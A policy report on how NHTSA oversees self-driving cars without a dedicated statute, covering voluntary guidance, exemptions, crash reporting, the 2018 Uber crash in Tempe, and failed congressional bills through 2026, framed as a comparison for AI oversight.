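# Regulating Self-Driving Cars by Agency Order, and What It Suggests for AI Oversight Without Legislation

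## How a US agency can regulate a new machine under an old statute

Self-driving cars, in which hardware and software replace the human driver, carry passengers on public roads in the United States, although Congress has never passed a statute written for them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, oversees them at the federal level. Its powers come from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act), which was written when every car had a human driver. Lawmakers have tried to add to those powers, most recently through bills such as the House's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, introduced that February. Meanwhile, NHTSA has used its existing powers, and the states have supplied much of the remaining regulation through permits and traffic law.

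Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also operate without a federal statute written for them. If Congress does not legislate on AI, how far can the self-driving record help predict what oversight will look like and whether it will work?

This report judges each legal instrument by its durability, legal exposure and safety outcomes. Durability is how long the instrument stays in force, and how much of its original content survives, through changes of administration, expiry dates and lawsuits. Legal exposure is the chance that a court would strike the instrument down if a company sued. That chance grew in June 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Safety outcomes are the changes in crashes, injuries and deaths, and whether the instrument contributed to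 them. An instrument can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, guidance that places few demands on companies may last for years because nobody has a reason to sue over it, yet do nothing for safety.

### Certification without approval

In many countries, a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The United States has no such step. Under section 30115 of the U.S. Code (*Certification of compliance*), the manufacturer itself certifies that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards (FMVSS), which are binding rules on how vehicles and their parts must perform. Another section, *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment*, bars the sale of a new vehicle that fails an applicable standard or lacks the certification. NHTSA then picks vehicles from the fleet, tests them, and pursues the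 manufacturer if it finds a problem. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, published in September 2016, states that the agency has no authority to pre-approve vehicles or technologies. A company needs to approach NHTSA only if its design will not, or may not, comply with a standard.

James Owens wrote in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology*, while he led the agency, that the standards cover "a relatively small part" of vehicles and equipment. Everything else falls under one general requirement that a vehicle may not present an unreasonable risk to safety. A company can therefore add a computer that drives to an ordinary car, leave the steering wheel and pedals in place, and put the car on the road without federal permission. Owens wrote that there were no regulatory barriers to deploying the technology, only a difficulty for unusual vehicle designs that depart from the standards.

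In 2016 the Department of Transportation itself described this tradition as one of "reactive, post-sale enforcement". Owens defended it by arguing that industry introduced nearly every major safety invention, from seat belts to electronic stability control, before regulators acted. He also cited air bags, which NHTSA required before it understood them well. Early models killed or seriously injured people, women in particular, who sat too close to the steering wheel. The argument has force, but he passed quickly over the risk that the first public evidence of a fault will be a crash if nobody checks a machine before sale.

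Whether any of this applies to driving software depends on how the U.S. Code defines motor vehicle equipment. The definition includes "any system, part, or component of a motor vehicle as originally manufactured", along with parts sold later as improvements or additions. In its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), NHTSA took the position that automated driving and driver assistance systems, including their software, are both equipment under this definition. The wording easily supports that reading, since a driving computer is a component of a car in the ordinary sense and Congress did not limit the definition to mechanical parts.

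### The SAE levels

Regulators classify driving automation using J3016, a scale published by the engineering standards body SAE. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both at once in some circumstances, but a human must supervise at all times. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task in some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human ready to take over within its set conditions, and a Level 5 system isn't limited to set conditions. Systems at Level 3 and above are called automated driving systems (ADS).

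The scale describes what a system is meant to do, not how well it drives. Under the 2025 order, a prototype counts as an ADS if its maker intends the mature version to be one, even if a safety operator is in the seat. By the same logic, a Level 2 car that drives for an hour without a human correction is still Level 2.

Much of the law depends on that label. State law on human drivers applies in full to the licensed person driving with Level 2 assistance, but a vehicle with a Level 4 system may have nobody in it to license or fine. NHTSA also demands more information about an ADS. The 2025 order covers ADS crashes in which a vehicle is towed away, and many that cause only property damage, but not Level 2 crashes of the same kind. Level 3 doesn't fit neatly into either category, because NHTSA counts it as an ADS, but its 2016 policy grouped it with the lower levels as a technology that still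 needs a licensed driver.

### The instruments, from advice to binding rule

The Safety Act gives its powers to the Secretary of Transportation, who delegates them to NHTSA. In practice the agency can choose among six instruments. The weakest is guidance, a published statement of the agency's views or advice. The Safety Act sets no procedure for issuing guidance, and a new administration can withdraw or replace it just as easily. Under a 2015 amendment to section 30111 of the U.S. Code, guidelines on vehicle safety bind neither companies nor the Secretary, and NHTSA may not bring an enforcement action or sign a settlement merely because a company departed from them. It must point to a violation of a statute, standard or regulation.

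An interpretation letter states how NHTSA reads existing law on a particular set of facts. Anyone may request one, the agency's Chief Counsel signs it, and there is no public comment. Letters have historically taken several months to several years, but in its 2016 fact sheet *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety*, NHTSA promised to answer simple questions about automated vehicles within 60 days. A letter states the agency's opinion at the time of signing, and the agency can revise or revoke it. It cannot change the substance of a rule.

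The best-known example of what an agency can and cannot do by letter is NHTSA's reply to Google on February 4, 2016. Google planned a car with no steering wheel or pedals and asked who its "driver" would be, because the regulations define the driver as the occupant seated immediately behind the steering control. NHTSA (2016) agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver. But the braking standard requires a brake that works "by means of a foot control", and the agency concluded that no reading of "driver" could satisfy this requirement, since the system has no feet. Another rule requires that the driver be able to operate certain controls. NHTSA accepted Google's reading of that rule but had no test to confirm that a computer could "operate" the controls, so it would not treat the car as compliant. It directed Google to seek exemptions while it considered changing the rules.

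Less than five years later, the agency moved away from part of that reasoning. In a notice, NHTSA (2020) restated what it called its longstanding position that test procedures govern the agency's own compliance testing and that manufacturers need not design vehicles that those procedures can test. This is hard to reconcile with the Google letter, in which NHTSA had required a test procedure, or some other means of verification, before it would accept a company's certification. A company that had planned around the letter would have had no legal right to keep the agency to it.

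Exemptions have more formal weight, because they make lawful a sale that would otherwise be illegal. Section 30113, the U.S. Code's *General exemptions*, lets the Secretary free a manufacturer temporarily from particular standards; people in the field call the result a Part 555 exemption, after the implementing regulation. The manufacturer applies, NHTSA publishes the application and takes public comments, and the agency must then find that the exemption serves the public interest and meets one of four further grounds:

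- compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply;
- the exemption would ease the development or field evaluation of a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard requires;
- it would ease the development or field evaluation of a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering safety; or
- the standard would keep off the market a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of ordinary vehicles.

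The hardship ground is open only to companies that make no more than 10,000 vehicles a year, and an exemption on that ground lasts up to three years. On the other three grounds, an exemption lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12-month period. NHTSA can attach whatever terms it considers appropriate, and those terms bind only the company that holds the exemption. The exemption expires automatically unless the company reapplies and the agency makes the same findings again. Exemption practice since 2020 has tested whether exemptions this limited can support a whole industry. Section 30114 separately allows exemptions for research and demonstrations, with no cap on the number of vehicles.

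Besides granting exemptions, NHTSA can order companies to report information. Section 30166 allows the Secretary to require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions", by general or special order. The agency drafts the order and serves it on named companies, which must comply from the time they are served. NHTSA used this power in 2021 for its standing order on crashes involving automation. The order does not have to go through the process for making a safety standard, but the White House budget office must clear the collection of information under the Paperwork Reduction Act. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) requests three more years of that clearance. A company that fails to report faces civil penalties, which in 2025 were up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also amend or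 narrow the order, or let it expire.

The recall is NHTSA's strongest power against a single company, and it does not require a standard. The U.S. Code defines a defect to include any defect in performance, construction, a component or material. Under section 30118 of the Code, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a recall can begin in two ways. Usually, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it relates to safety must notify NHTSA and the owners and provide a free remedy. If the company does not act, NHTSA can investigate and make an initial decision that a defect exists. It must publish that decision and notify the manufacturer of the information behind it. The agency can make a final decision and order the company to notify owners and fix the vehicles only after the company and any other interested person have had a chance to respond.

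A manufacturer can challenge such an order in a federal district court. While the case is pending, *49 USC 30121* lets NHTSA require the company to send owners a provisional notice that describes the alleged defect and discloses the dispute. The manufacturer can also escape the order by persuading NHTSA, after public notice and comment, that the defect is inconsequential to safety. The recall power is useful for regulating driverless cars because it covers technology that no standard mentions. However, NHTSA has to show an unreasonable risk case by case, usually after something has gone wrong.

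The federal safety standard ranks highest among NHTSA's tools and binds every manufacturer of the vehicles or equipment it covers. NHTSA makes one through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it proposes a text, takes public comments, and issues a final rule that normally takes effect between 180 days and a year later. The agency must follow the same procedure to change or repeal a standard, so standards tend to outlast the officials who wrote them. By statute, each standard must be practicable, meet the need for safety and "be stated in objective terms". Owens took the last condition to require test procedures that anyone with the means could repeat with the same result, and concluded that regulation has to wait until a technology matures.

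That wait could be very long for automated driving. Developers change the software constantly, and in July 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* still noted a lack of consensus on how to evaluate the technology. NHTSA had conceded in the Google letter that rulemaking can be so slow that it is "ill-suited" as a first response to fast-changing vehicle technologies. So although rules have the broadest reach and are the most likely to last, they are also the hardest tool for an agency to use on a new machine.

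### When the vehicle is also the driver

The federal government has traditionally regulated the vehicle, while the states have regulated the person who drives it. According to NHTSA's *Automated Vehicles* page, states license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic laws, set insurance and liability rules, and conduct safety inspections if they choose. This division works because a car and its driver are normally separate.

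An automated driving system (ADS) is both a driver and a piece of equipment. In its letter to Google, NHTSA wrote that an item of motor vehicle equipment "is actually driving the vehicle". A state rule that a driverless car must pull over for an ambulance is a traffic law, of the sort that states have always applied to drivers, but it is also a requirement about how equipment performs, which sounds like a federal matter. A state permit that depends on how well the system drives is ambiguous in the same way.

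The law on preemption, the displacement of state or local law by federal law, settles only part of this. Under section 30103(b), once a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may have its own standard for the "same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical, although states may demand more of vehicles they buy for their own use. Guidance, interpretation letters and orders to report are not federal safety standards, so they do not displace state law under this clause. NHTSA has no performance standard for automated driving as such, and until it writes one the clause leaves the states considerable room. But a state that set its own braking distance for driverless cars would invite the objection that a federal braking standard already covers that aspect of performance.

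Under section 30103(e), compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", so someone hurt by a car that met every standard can still sue its maker in a state court. But courts can block some of these suits through implied preemption, which comes from case law rather than the statute's wording, as Duke University (2021) explains in an annotated analysis of the Safety Act. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had a driver's air bag, because the federal standard of the time had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a claim over a lap-only seat belt, although the standard had permitted that belt too. Crowell & Moring's *Compliance with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards May Not Equal Preemption* explains that the outcomes differed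 because of whether preserving the manufacturer's choice was a significant objective of the standard. Because there is no federal standard for automated driving, a robotaxi company cannot use this defence for how its software drives, and state juries can still judge it.

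## 2016 to 2026: voluntary guidance in place of a performance standard

No federal safety standard tests how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. NHTSA has relied on guidance instead, beginning with the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016. NHTSA said at the time that guidance would be quicker than rulemaking and that later rules might make parts of the guidance binding. Ten years later, the guidance is still voluntary.

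### The 2016 policy and its replacement

In the 2016 policy, NHTSA asked each company for a Safety Assessment letter covering 15 areas, from cybersecurity to the safe state a car should reach if its system fails. The company would say whether it met the guidance in each area, and a named official would sign each answer. NHTSA expected the letter at least four months before a company began testing a new automated feature on public roads. It also wanted a new letter after any significant update, such as one that let the car drive faster or on other types of road. The request could not take effect until NHTSA completed a review under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

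About a year later, under a new administration, the U.S. Department of Transportation replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*. The new edition replaced the letter with a looser document, the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment.

| | September 2016 | September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | 15 | 12 |
| Sent to | NHTSA's chief counsel | The public |
| Timing | Four months before road testing | Encouraged before testing, but no need to delay |
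| Possible answers | Meets the guidance, does not meet it, or not applicable | Considered, or not applicable |
| Systems covered | ADS, with a separate assessment for Level 2 | ADS only |
| Legal prospects | Might become mandatory | "no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism" |

The Department dropped three areas from the list, which were privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification. It also stopped asking companies to record near misses and to plan how they would share crash data with one another. Officials said the shorter list left out unnecessary elements, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. Dept. of Transportation Issues New Autonomous-Vehicle Guidelines*.

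The change in what companies could answer probably mattered more than the shorter list. Under the 2016 policy, a company official might have had to sign a statement that the car fell short in some area. Under the 2017 version, a company could truthfully write that it had "considered" an element even if it had done nothing about it. The four-month notice would also have given NHTSA time to ask questions before a car reached the road, although the agency had no power to withhold approval.

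In the next two editions, the Department asked little more of companies. In October 2018 it published *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, which extended the guidance to its other agencies, including those for trucks and public transport. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, is an independent federal agency that investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not order them. It found that the 2018 edition had the same weaknesses as the previous one: the guidance was cursory, companies did not have to submit reports, and nobody assessed the reports they did submit.

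The 2020 edition, *Automated Vehicles 4.0*, set out principles for the federal government's own work on the technology. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Vehicles Comprehensive Plan* turned those principles into three goals: transparency, modernized regulation and a transportation system prepared for automation. FreightWaves' *DOT plots path for automated trucking* described the plan as one of Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao's last announcements before she resigned in January 2021.

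The 2016 policy therefore lasted about a year. The 12 elements of 2017 have lasted about nine years, through two changes of administration, probably because they required so little of companies and officials and carried almost no legal risk.

### What companies filed

In a self-assessment, a company publicly describes how it deals with the 12 elements. These include the conditions in which the system is meant to drive, how it detects and responds to objects, how it falls back to a safe state, and how the company has tested it. The Department wanted the documents to be concise and told companies to leave out confidential business information. Outsiders could therefore read a company's account of its approach but would rarely find the data needed to check it.

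Companies were slow to file safety self-assessments. Soon after the guidance came out, Consumer Watchdog's *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments Shows NHTSA’s Voluntary Standards* reported that only Waymo, Google's sister company, had published one. The advocacy group thought Waymo's assessment read more like a marketing brochure than a detailed safety analysis. By early 2019, NHTSA could name 12 organizations that had filed. That November, the NTSB counted 16, while 62 developers held permits to test in California alone.

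Some later filings were better. In 2020 the NTSB investigator Ensar Becic said that 23 of the 66 companies with California permits had filed reports, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. He called some of the reports "quite detailed and technical" and others "marketing brochures". But NTSB's web page *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, still online in August 2026, says the reports have "a very limited benefit" because they are voluntary and NHTSA does not evaluate them, and that many lack meaningful safety or technical information.

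In August 2026, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index listed 26 companies and, separately, nine whose links the agency had removed as inactive. Tesla was in neither list, although it plans to sell rides in a robotaxi without manual controls. Robomart was one of the nine, and NHTSA was reviewing its application for a federal exemption that summer, so a company can evidently seek an exemption without keeping a self-assessment online.

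The two sides of the debate over these assessments have barely changed their positions. In Consumer Reports' *CU comments to NHTSA on the 2017 guidance for automated driving systems*, Consumers Union argued that NHTSA should require the assessments and make sure they contained enough detail. The carmakers' trade group, Auto Innovators, wanted them to remain a voluntary way to inform the agency and the public. The low filing numbers support Consumers Union's position. Most permit holders in the largest testing state ignored the voluntary scheme for years, so it failed if its aim was public transparency.

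### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing with its own ADS struck and killed a 49-year-old woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise.

The NTSB's November 2019 report describes several failures, any of which might have been survivable alone. The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but did not classify her correctly or predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay braking briefly after detecting an emergency. They had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking because its radar could interfere with Uber's.

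The only remaining safeguard was the human supervisor, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB saw her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber had increased this risk about five months earlier by cutting the crew from two people to one. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the video, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan.

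The Volvo met every applicable federal safety standard when it left the factory, and Uber's equipment did not change that. No standard required the emergency braking that Uber switched off. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car. Uber published a self-assessment under the federal guidance in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash.

The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Board members also sharply criticized NHTSA, though it was not on the list. At the board's meeting, Jennifer Homendy said the agency had "put technology advancement here before saving lives", Krisher reported for the Associated Press.

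The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from anyone testing an ADS on public roads, and that it evaluate whether each one contains appropriate safeguards. The board accepted that nobody had a standard way to measure how well an ADS perceives its surroundings, but argued that this made a review of the whole safety plan more necessary. Even without such a measure, a reviewer can notice that a company has one distracted-driving policy, one operator per car and nobody checking the cameras.

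Such a review might have prevented the Tempe crash, depending on what NHTSA could have done about an inadequate report. The agency could probably have used its power to demand information to compel the reports. But it cannot approve vehicles in advance, so a company with a weak plan could have filed it and carried on, unless publicity, a state or the threat of a recall stopped it.

### What changed after the crash

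Uber changed the most. It stopped road tests the next day and resumed them in December 2018 with two people in each car, a top speed of 25 miles per hour, and cameras that alerted a supervisor when the operator looked away. It also set up a safety department. When Uber ran the Tempe scenario through its September 2018 software, the software recognized the pedestrian and braked in time to avoid her. Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that in August 2020 the company promised to publish more safety information. Uber later sold the self-driving unit.

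The states responded unevenly. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing but, as of the NTSB's report, had not tightened the rules for other companies. Pennsylvania published testing guidance that drew heavily on the crash. Officials there accepted a federal self-assessment as part of a permit application, and it had some use because they read it and asked every applicant for more detail or clarification before granting a permit.

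NHTSA declined to act on either recommendation. NHTSA (2020) replied in March that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information for safety. It called the voluntary approach the best and quickest route to transparency and promised to reconsider once understanding had improved. The agency also refused a truckers' association's request to make reporting to its road-test database mandatory, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory*.

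The NTSB was still pressing NHTSA to act in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). By August 2026, the board's web page marked its recommendations to Uber and to the association of state motor vehicle administrators as closed, but not its two to NHTSA. The main federal change came separately, through a 2021 NHTSA order requiring companies to report crashes. The order gave the agency evidence about failures on the road but did not require anyone to submit a safety plan beforehand.

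### The search for a performance standard, 2025 to 2026

Federal officials began considering a performance standard again in 2025. Since then they have issued a framework, held a forum, voted for a UN regulation, funded a consortium and published a national strategy, but none of these requires a company to show that its system drives competently.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced the Trump administration's automated vehicle framework in April 2025. The framework added no duties of its own, but Duffy said it would bring the country closer to a single national standard. According to Future Transport-News' *Trump administration introduces new US automated vehicle framework*, NHTSA would keep its crash-reporting order but streamline it.

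At the first AV Safety Forum, in Washington on March 10, 2026, Duffy focused on removing requirements. Transport Topics' *Duffy Touts Safety Potential for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes him asking whether a car with no driver needs windshield wipers. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, promised new safety guidance at the forum, according to the law firm Covington (2026). In June the agency withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight program that the Biden administration had proposed.

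The most developed text is a global technical regulation that a UN working party spent five years drafting. It sets common performance requirements and assessment methods for vehicles with an ADS. On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum approved it with the support of the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. As Covington explains, the vote did not make it law in the United States. NHTSA would have to put the text through its own rulemaking, and the agency has not said how much of it would be kept. Even so, the vote weakens the claim that experts cannot agree on how to assess these systems, because the world's main car-making countries have now agreed on at least one approach.

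In a letter dated July 8, 2026, described by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), NHTSA warned developers of driverless systems about how their cars behave around emergency crews, a problem police and firefighters had been reporting. In a Bloomberg interview, reprinted as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison said that people arriving at an emergency do not bring extra staff to move a stranded robotaxi. He wanted companies to know that such interference was "not acceptable". The letter creates no legal duty and matters mainly because NHTSA can open a defect investigation if the behavior continues.

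On July 30 the agency announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE, the engineering body behind the automation levels. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes the consortium's purpose as gathering data and speeding up the first performance standards for automated vehicles. Any test the consortium drafts will be binding only if NHTSA adopts it through rulemaking. The campaign group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety insisted that the project must not replace binding federal requirements, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

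The Department published its national strategy for fiscal years 2026 to 2030 on September 3, 2026. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) explains that the strategy supersedes the Department's policy statements since 2016 and creates no binding obligations. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance to replace the 2017 edition, which is expected to cover remote operation, software updates, safety management and emergency responders.

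The strategy's most important promise is an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on ADS competence, which asks the public what a rule might contain before ordinary rulemaking begins. Morrison told Bloomberg that the agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, so that a manufacturer can be certain whether its vehicle passes. Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

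That would be fast for this field. NHTSA issued an advance notice in 2018 on a pilot program that might have informed ADS standards, and later another on a framework for ADS safety, but neither produced a standard. The Department's trucking regulator has been even slower. In 2018 it began asking how its rules should apply to automated trucks, and it asked again in 2023, but it had not published a proposal by the time of the strategy, according to Lockridge (2026) in *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*.

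The schedule also looks doubtful because the consortium, if it runs for its full three years, will finish about six months after the president's term ends. In addition, a 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulation. This may be the smaller obstacle, since NHTSA published 14 rules removing obsolete text on one day in June 2026. NHTSA could issue a final competence standard before 2029, but the record makes a proposed rule or another round of comments more likely.

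### Whether NHTSA was right to wait

The case for waiting was strong at first. A standard must be objective, and in 2017 the Department stated that no single standard existed for judging how a company handled any of the safety elements. Uber's software changed so much in the six months after Tempe that a test designed around the March 2018 version would have been out of date by the autumn. A rule that required one design could have kept better ones off the road.

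A poor test can also make driving more dangerous. California requires companies to report how often their systems disengage and hand control back to a human. The NTSB noted the criticism that a company could improve its figures by letting the system keep driving when it should disengage. A federal pass mark based on the same figure would have created that incentive nationwide.

But these are arguments against a premature driving test, and NHTSA used them to reject the NTSB's request that it collect and review safety plans. Such plans can differ from company to company and change with the technology. The agency's appeal to a lack of consensus was also partly circular, because developers were unlikely to agree on how to evaluate safety information while most of them published little of it and no federal official assessed what they did publish.

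The case for waiting has also weakened as companies have moved from testing to carrying paying passengers. In the July interview, Bloomberg reported that Waymo had recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that its vehicles had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Those are specific, foreseeable situations that a regulator could describe and test. Safety groups have long wanted stricter evaluation before deployment, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, while industry groups emphasize the safety benefits of deploying the technology. A test limited to a few such situations would not settle that dispute, but a regulator could write one without specifying how the software works.

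NHTSA's brake proposal of June 2026 would no longer require a driverless car to have a brake pedal, but the car would still have to stop within the same distance as any other car. No federal standard yet covers whether the system brakes when it should, which the agency calls "an independent question".

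## 2017 to 2026: why Congress passed no self-driving statute

Congress came closest to a self-driving statute in September 2017, when the House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. No comprehensive bill has passed either chamber since. Under most of the bills, companies would document the safety of their systems for NHTSA in exchange for relief from some state rules and from federal standards written for human drivers.

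### The House and Senate bills of 2017

The SELF DRIVE Act had unanimous support in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House leaders then brought it to the floor under a procedure meant for noncontroversial bills (Canis, *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment*, 2021). A Senate committee approved its own version, the AV START Act, by voice vote on October 4, 2017 (Congressional Research Service, *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Deployment*, 2017). Both bills would have greatly raised the exemption cap of 2,500 vehicles a year.

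| | SELF DRIVE Act (House) | AV START Act (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | No state rules on design, construction or performance unless identical to federal law | Similar ban, ending once NHTSA set standards for these vehicles |
| Yearly exemption cap per company | 25,000, then 50,000, then 100,000 | 15,000, then 40,000, then 80,000, with more on request |
| Safety evidence | A certification explaining how the company addressed safety | A report covering nine areas |
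| Heavy trucks | Not covered | Not covered |
| Furthest stage | Passed the House | Approved in committee |

Either bill would have made something like the voluntary self-assessment mandatory, two years before the NTSB asked for such a requirement. But as Canis points out, neither bill required NHTSA to set up a way to evaluate what companies submitted.

The Senate bill, AV START, met opposition over when it would preempt state rules. Existing law displaces state rules only once a federal standard is in effect, but AV START would have banned them until NHTSA wrote standards. In March 2018, five Democratic senators objected that the ban would continue "even if federal safety standards are never developed", according to a press release from Sen. Tom Udall's office. They also wanted self-driving cars to be no more likely to crash than existing cars.

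The senators' worry about preemption was realistic. Unless the bill had made NHTSA work faster, states would have gone about eight years with neither a federal standard nor the power to write their own. They wrote four days before Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, so the crash did not prompt their opposition, though it probably did not help the bill.

A second dispute concerned forced arbitration, in which a contract sends a customer's claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A robotaxi company could put such a clause in the terms that passengers accept on their phones. Ten senators warned manufacturers in writing that the practice could deny a "day in court" to someone hurt by a defective or hacked vehicle, according to *Ten Senators Seek Information from Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office.

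In *American Association for Justice Places Trial Lawyer Interests over Saving Lives*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which wanted the bill to pass, blamed the trial lawyers' association for holding up the Senate vote. It argued that the lawyers had seized on the bill after losing a Supreme Court case on employment arbitration in May 2018. That can only be part of the explanation, since the five senators had raised their objections two months before the ruling.

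Senate committee staff tried to rescue the bill with a new draft on December 3, 2018. The draft protected claims under state law and limited arbitration over deaths and injuries until new federal standards took effect. It also required exempted vehicles to match the overall safety of ordinary ones. The trial lawyers' association said the same day that it could support the language on arbitration and preemption. By Friday it had read the rest of the draft and opposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*.

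Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who co-sponsored the bill, had called the lawyers' support key to winning over most Democrats. He needed Democratic votes to attach the bill to a year-end spending package. Congress adjourned without a Senate vote.

### Drafts and amendments, 2019 to 2024

In the next Congress, House and Senate committees tried to write a joint bill. They released parts of it in February 2020, according to Jones Day's *House Committee to Discuss Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), but those parts did not cover companies' liability for crashes. Rozen's *Self-Driving Car Bill Drafts Silent on Maker Accountability* reported that Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would oppose any bill that allowed forced arbitration. By March, aides and lobbyists said arbitration was again the main obstacle, according to Morning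 Consult's *Self-Driving Bill's Path to Passage Hits a Familiar Obstacle* (2020).

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, reintroduced the SELF DRIVE Act that September. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had been a leading supporter, did not join him, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Car Bill Reintroduced in House Minus Biggest Backer*. Insurance Journal's *Congress Parks Self-Driving Car Regulation Until 2021* (2020) reported that she agreed the matter was urgent but said the bill would not pass that year. The new version again left out commercial vehicles, according to the summary on ProPublica. It went to three House committees but did not advance.

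In 2021 Thune and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, tried to attach self-driving provisions to a large Senate bill on research and competition with China. Their amendment would have raised the exemption cap to 80,000 vehicles within three years and let companies ask for more a year later, according to Open Road Law Blog's *Proposed Amendment to Advance Self-Driving Cars Is Postponed Amidst Rising Safety Concerns* (2021).

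Organized labor opposed the amendment. In a letter to senators, *Transportation Labor Opposes Anti-Worker, Anti-Safety Automated Vehicles Proposal* (2021), the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of 33 unions, complained that the amendment had no provisions, such as retraining, for workers who might lose their jobs. The federation also argued that the amendment amounted to trusting manufacturers on safety. But Sen. John Thune said in a speech published by his office (2021) that no automated vehicle would reach the road until NHTSA certified that it was at least as safe as a conventional one. Both descriptions could be partly true if NHTSA's check applied only to vehicles that needed an exemption, because a self-driving car with a steering wheel and pedals may not need one.

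Thune said bipartisan agreement on the amendment had collapsed under pressure from "special interests", meaning the Teamsters union and trial lawyers. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, still hoped for a bill by the end of the year but called the remaining legal issues "very thorny" in *US push for self-driving vehicles faces union and lawyers opposition*. No law followed, and neither chamber voted on a comprehensive bill from 2022 to 2024.

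### Cars and trucks on separate tracks in 2026

Latta's SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 centers on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026) set out detailed terms two days before the bill's first vote. A company could not sell an automated driving system (ADS) without a safety case that explains, among other things, how the system obeys local traffic law and responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to write this duty into a federal safety standard, and could fine companies that violated it.

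However, NHTSA would not approve the safety case and would see it only on request. Once a company had developed a safety case, the bill would bar states from prohibiting the sale or introduction of its vehicles, even if NHTSA had never read the document.

States would keep their powers over traffic law, registration, insurance and safety inspections. They could also still regulate how vehicles operate, as long as the rules were "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the driving system. Bad driving is a matter of performance, so the courts would probably have to decide whether a state could still withdraw a permit because a robotaxi drove badly.

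The 2026 bill would leave the exemption cap unchanged but make it matter less, because federal standards could no longer require manual controls in a vehicle designed only for driverless use, as long as passengers could order it to stop safely and then get out. The bill would also create a national database of ADS crashes to replace NHTSA's standing order for those vehicles. States could see the data but could not require their own crash reports. Companies would report their mileage every quarter for at least five years, making crash rates easier to calculate.

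Tesla and Honda praised the bill (Fox News, *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California*). On February 10, 2026, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11. Every Democrat voted no (Legis1, *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*, 2026). Dingell withdrew her co-sponsorship and voted against the bill, but she still predicted a bipartisan law (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

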